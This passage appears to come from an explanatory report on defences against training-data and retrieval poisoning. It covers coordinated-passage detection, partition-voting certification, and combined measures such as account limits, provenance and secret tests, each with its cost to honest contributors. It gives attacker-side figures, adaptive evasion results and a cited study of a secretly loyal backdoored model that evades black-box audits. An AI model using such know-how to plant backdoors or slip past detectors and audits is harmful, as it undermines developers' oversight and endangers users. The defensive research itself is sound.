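The milder setting used a different embedding model, and its loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. Another version with similar results removed passages for 51% of attacked questions and 10% of honest ones. These rates better indicate how well CoordGuard can detect an attack.

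Most of the lost accuracy came from benign coordination, in which honest passages form a tight group. Of the honest questions on which CoordGuard reduced accuracy, 80% had all their supporting passages in the group it removed. On HotpotQA, another question set, always removing the group lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points and cut the attack's success rate from 0.735 to 0.309. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on whether honest evidence comes from one tight group of passages or several different ones.

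The study also measured what an attacker gives up by not coordinating. Without a defence, three planted passages succeeded 58% of the time and a single one 48%. When CoordGuard always removed the group, three passages succeeded 8% of the time and a single one 21%, so an attacker who expects CoordGuard would do better with one passage. But defences that rely on agreement limit a single passage to about 23%. Using both kinds of defence might leave the attacker without a good option, though each reduces accuracy on honest questions.

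Li and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks. Passages chosen to look less coordinated to CoordGuard raised the success rate from 0.180 to 0.219, still far below the 0.588 without a defence. Passages written to be less coordinated raised it to 0.290. The team did not optimise an attack against the complete system, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

### Limiting the harm without finding the poison

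A developer who can't find the poison can still limit its effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each, and letting the models vote. A hash function assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding one poisoned example changes only one part and at most one vote.

If 100 models vote 70 to 30, 19 poisoned examples can't change the result, but 20 could move 20 votes and produce a tie. This guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, and it holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

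The guarantee is useless against 250 poisoned examples. If the hash scattered them at random, they would reach about 92 of the 100 models, and the guarantee assumes that a single poisoned example can control a model's vote.

The actual result would probably be much better, because each model would train on only two or three poisoned examples. If a backdoor needed about 250 in each model, the attacker would have to place about 25,000 in total. An attacker who could choose where the examples went would need only about 5,000, or about 250 in each of 20 models, so keeping the hash function secret would still be sensible.

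Levine and Feizi tested their method on three sets of images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they could guarantee a correct answer for at least half of the test images even with more than 500 added poisons. The number was 20 for German traffic signs and only nine for CIFAR-10.

Splitting the data makes each model less accurate, especially on patterns that appear in only a few examples. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that many useful features are that rare. For example, if a true fact appears in 50 documents and the hash scatters them across 100 parts, only about 40 of the 100 models will be trained on it. The vote may suppress the fact, as it does poison, because most of the models never learned it.

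Later work has tried to reduce these drawbacks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models to get stronger guarantees. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained without poison. The tennis ball would violate this assumption because it fools ordinary ImageNet classifiers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from far fewer models, but only against attackers who change nothing except labels.

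Text is harder to protect because changing one word can change every word after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method by asking separately how many poisons it would take to change the output at all and how many it would take to produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 70 models vote for one next word, 25 for another, and 5 for a harmful one. Moving 23 votes from the first word to the second would make the second win, but the harmful word would need 33 of the first word's votes to win. A harmless change of wording doesn't matter much, so the number for the harmful output is often more useful.

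Voting among models that were each trained on part of the data could guarantee the choices of an AI agent using tools even if an attacker altered up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. In tests with actual backdoors, voting cut the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Training takes little more computation than usual because each model sees only part of the data, but the system must run every model to write each word. Ghitu and Wicker made this faster by fine-tuning only part of each model, which weakened the guarantees.

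### Combining defences, and what honest contributors pay

A developer could make evasion harder by combining several defences. One of the simplest is to limit how much text comes from any one source. In the model with a total shift of 500 units, suppose the developer accepts only 10 documents per account instead of 100. A poisoner with 1,000 documents would then need at least 100 accounts instead of 17. To hide from a test that linked the accounts, the poisoner would need about 2,780 instead of 278, because each account has less room for ordinary documents.

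But the same limit would discard 90 documents from an honest contributor who had written 100. The loss would be worst in small languages and specialist subjects, where a few people may have written most of the available text.

Provenance records show who supplied each document, when, and by what route. A developer can use them as the independent evidence needed to link accounts. Pathak and Sharma's proof doesn't cover these records because the information in them isn't in the documents. Pathak and Sharma note that open collections usually have no system for verifying identity.

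Keeping records of who contributed what would make anonymous contributions harder, which could put some people at risk. If the developer accepted unusual material only from trusted sources, it would exclude newcomers, who might be the only people writing about a neglected subject. The records wouldn't help if an attacker took over a trusted account.

Attackers have a harder time preparing for tests that are kept secret. Suppose a developer has 20 possible tests, and an attacker can make poison that evades any 15 of them. An attacker who knows which three tests the developer will run can evade all three. If the developer instead chooses three at random and keeps the choice secret, the attacker has only about a 40% chance of evading them all.

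Keeping the tests secret doesn't help if the poison has the same distribution as honest data in everything the tests measure. It also prevents contributors from finding out why the developer rejected their work or showing that the test was wrong. Outsiders can't check the false positive rate either. A developer could reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor see the tests.

A developer can also keep the data and test it again later with better detectors that the attacker couldn't have prepared for. Keeping the data as well as the model is important. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a language model that screened the training data found poison with high precision even when it was rare, while tests of the trained model's answers detected at most 3.3% of cases.

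Later audits don't protect people who use the model in the meantime. They also require the developer to store contributors' text and account records for longer, perhaps after some contributors have asked the developer to delete them. Someone accused years later may no longer have the drafts or messages that would show their work was honest.

Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs four independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, about 3.9% of honest contributors will fail at least one. Requiring two failures before taking action would reduce this to about 0.06%, but a poisoner could then fail one test without triggering action.

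However, the tests are unlikely to be independent for honest contributors. Members of a small-language community might write about the same local events, use the same template and share a library's internet connection. They could then fail several tests at once, and the developer might never have enough of their text to learn that this is normal for them.
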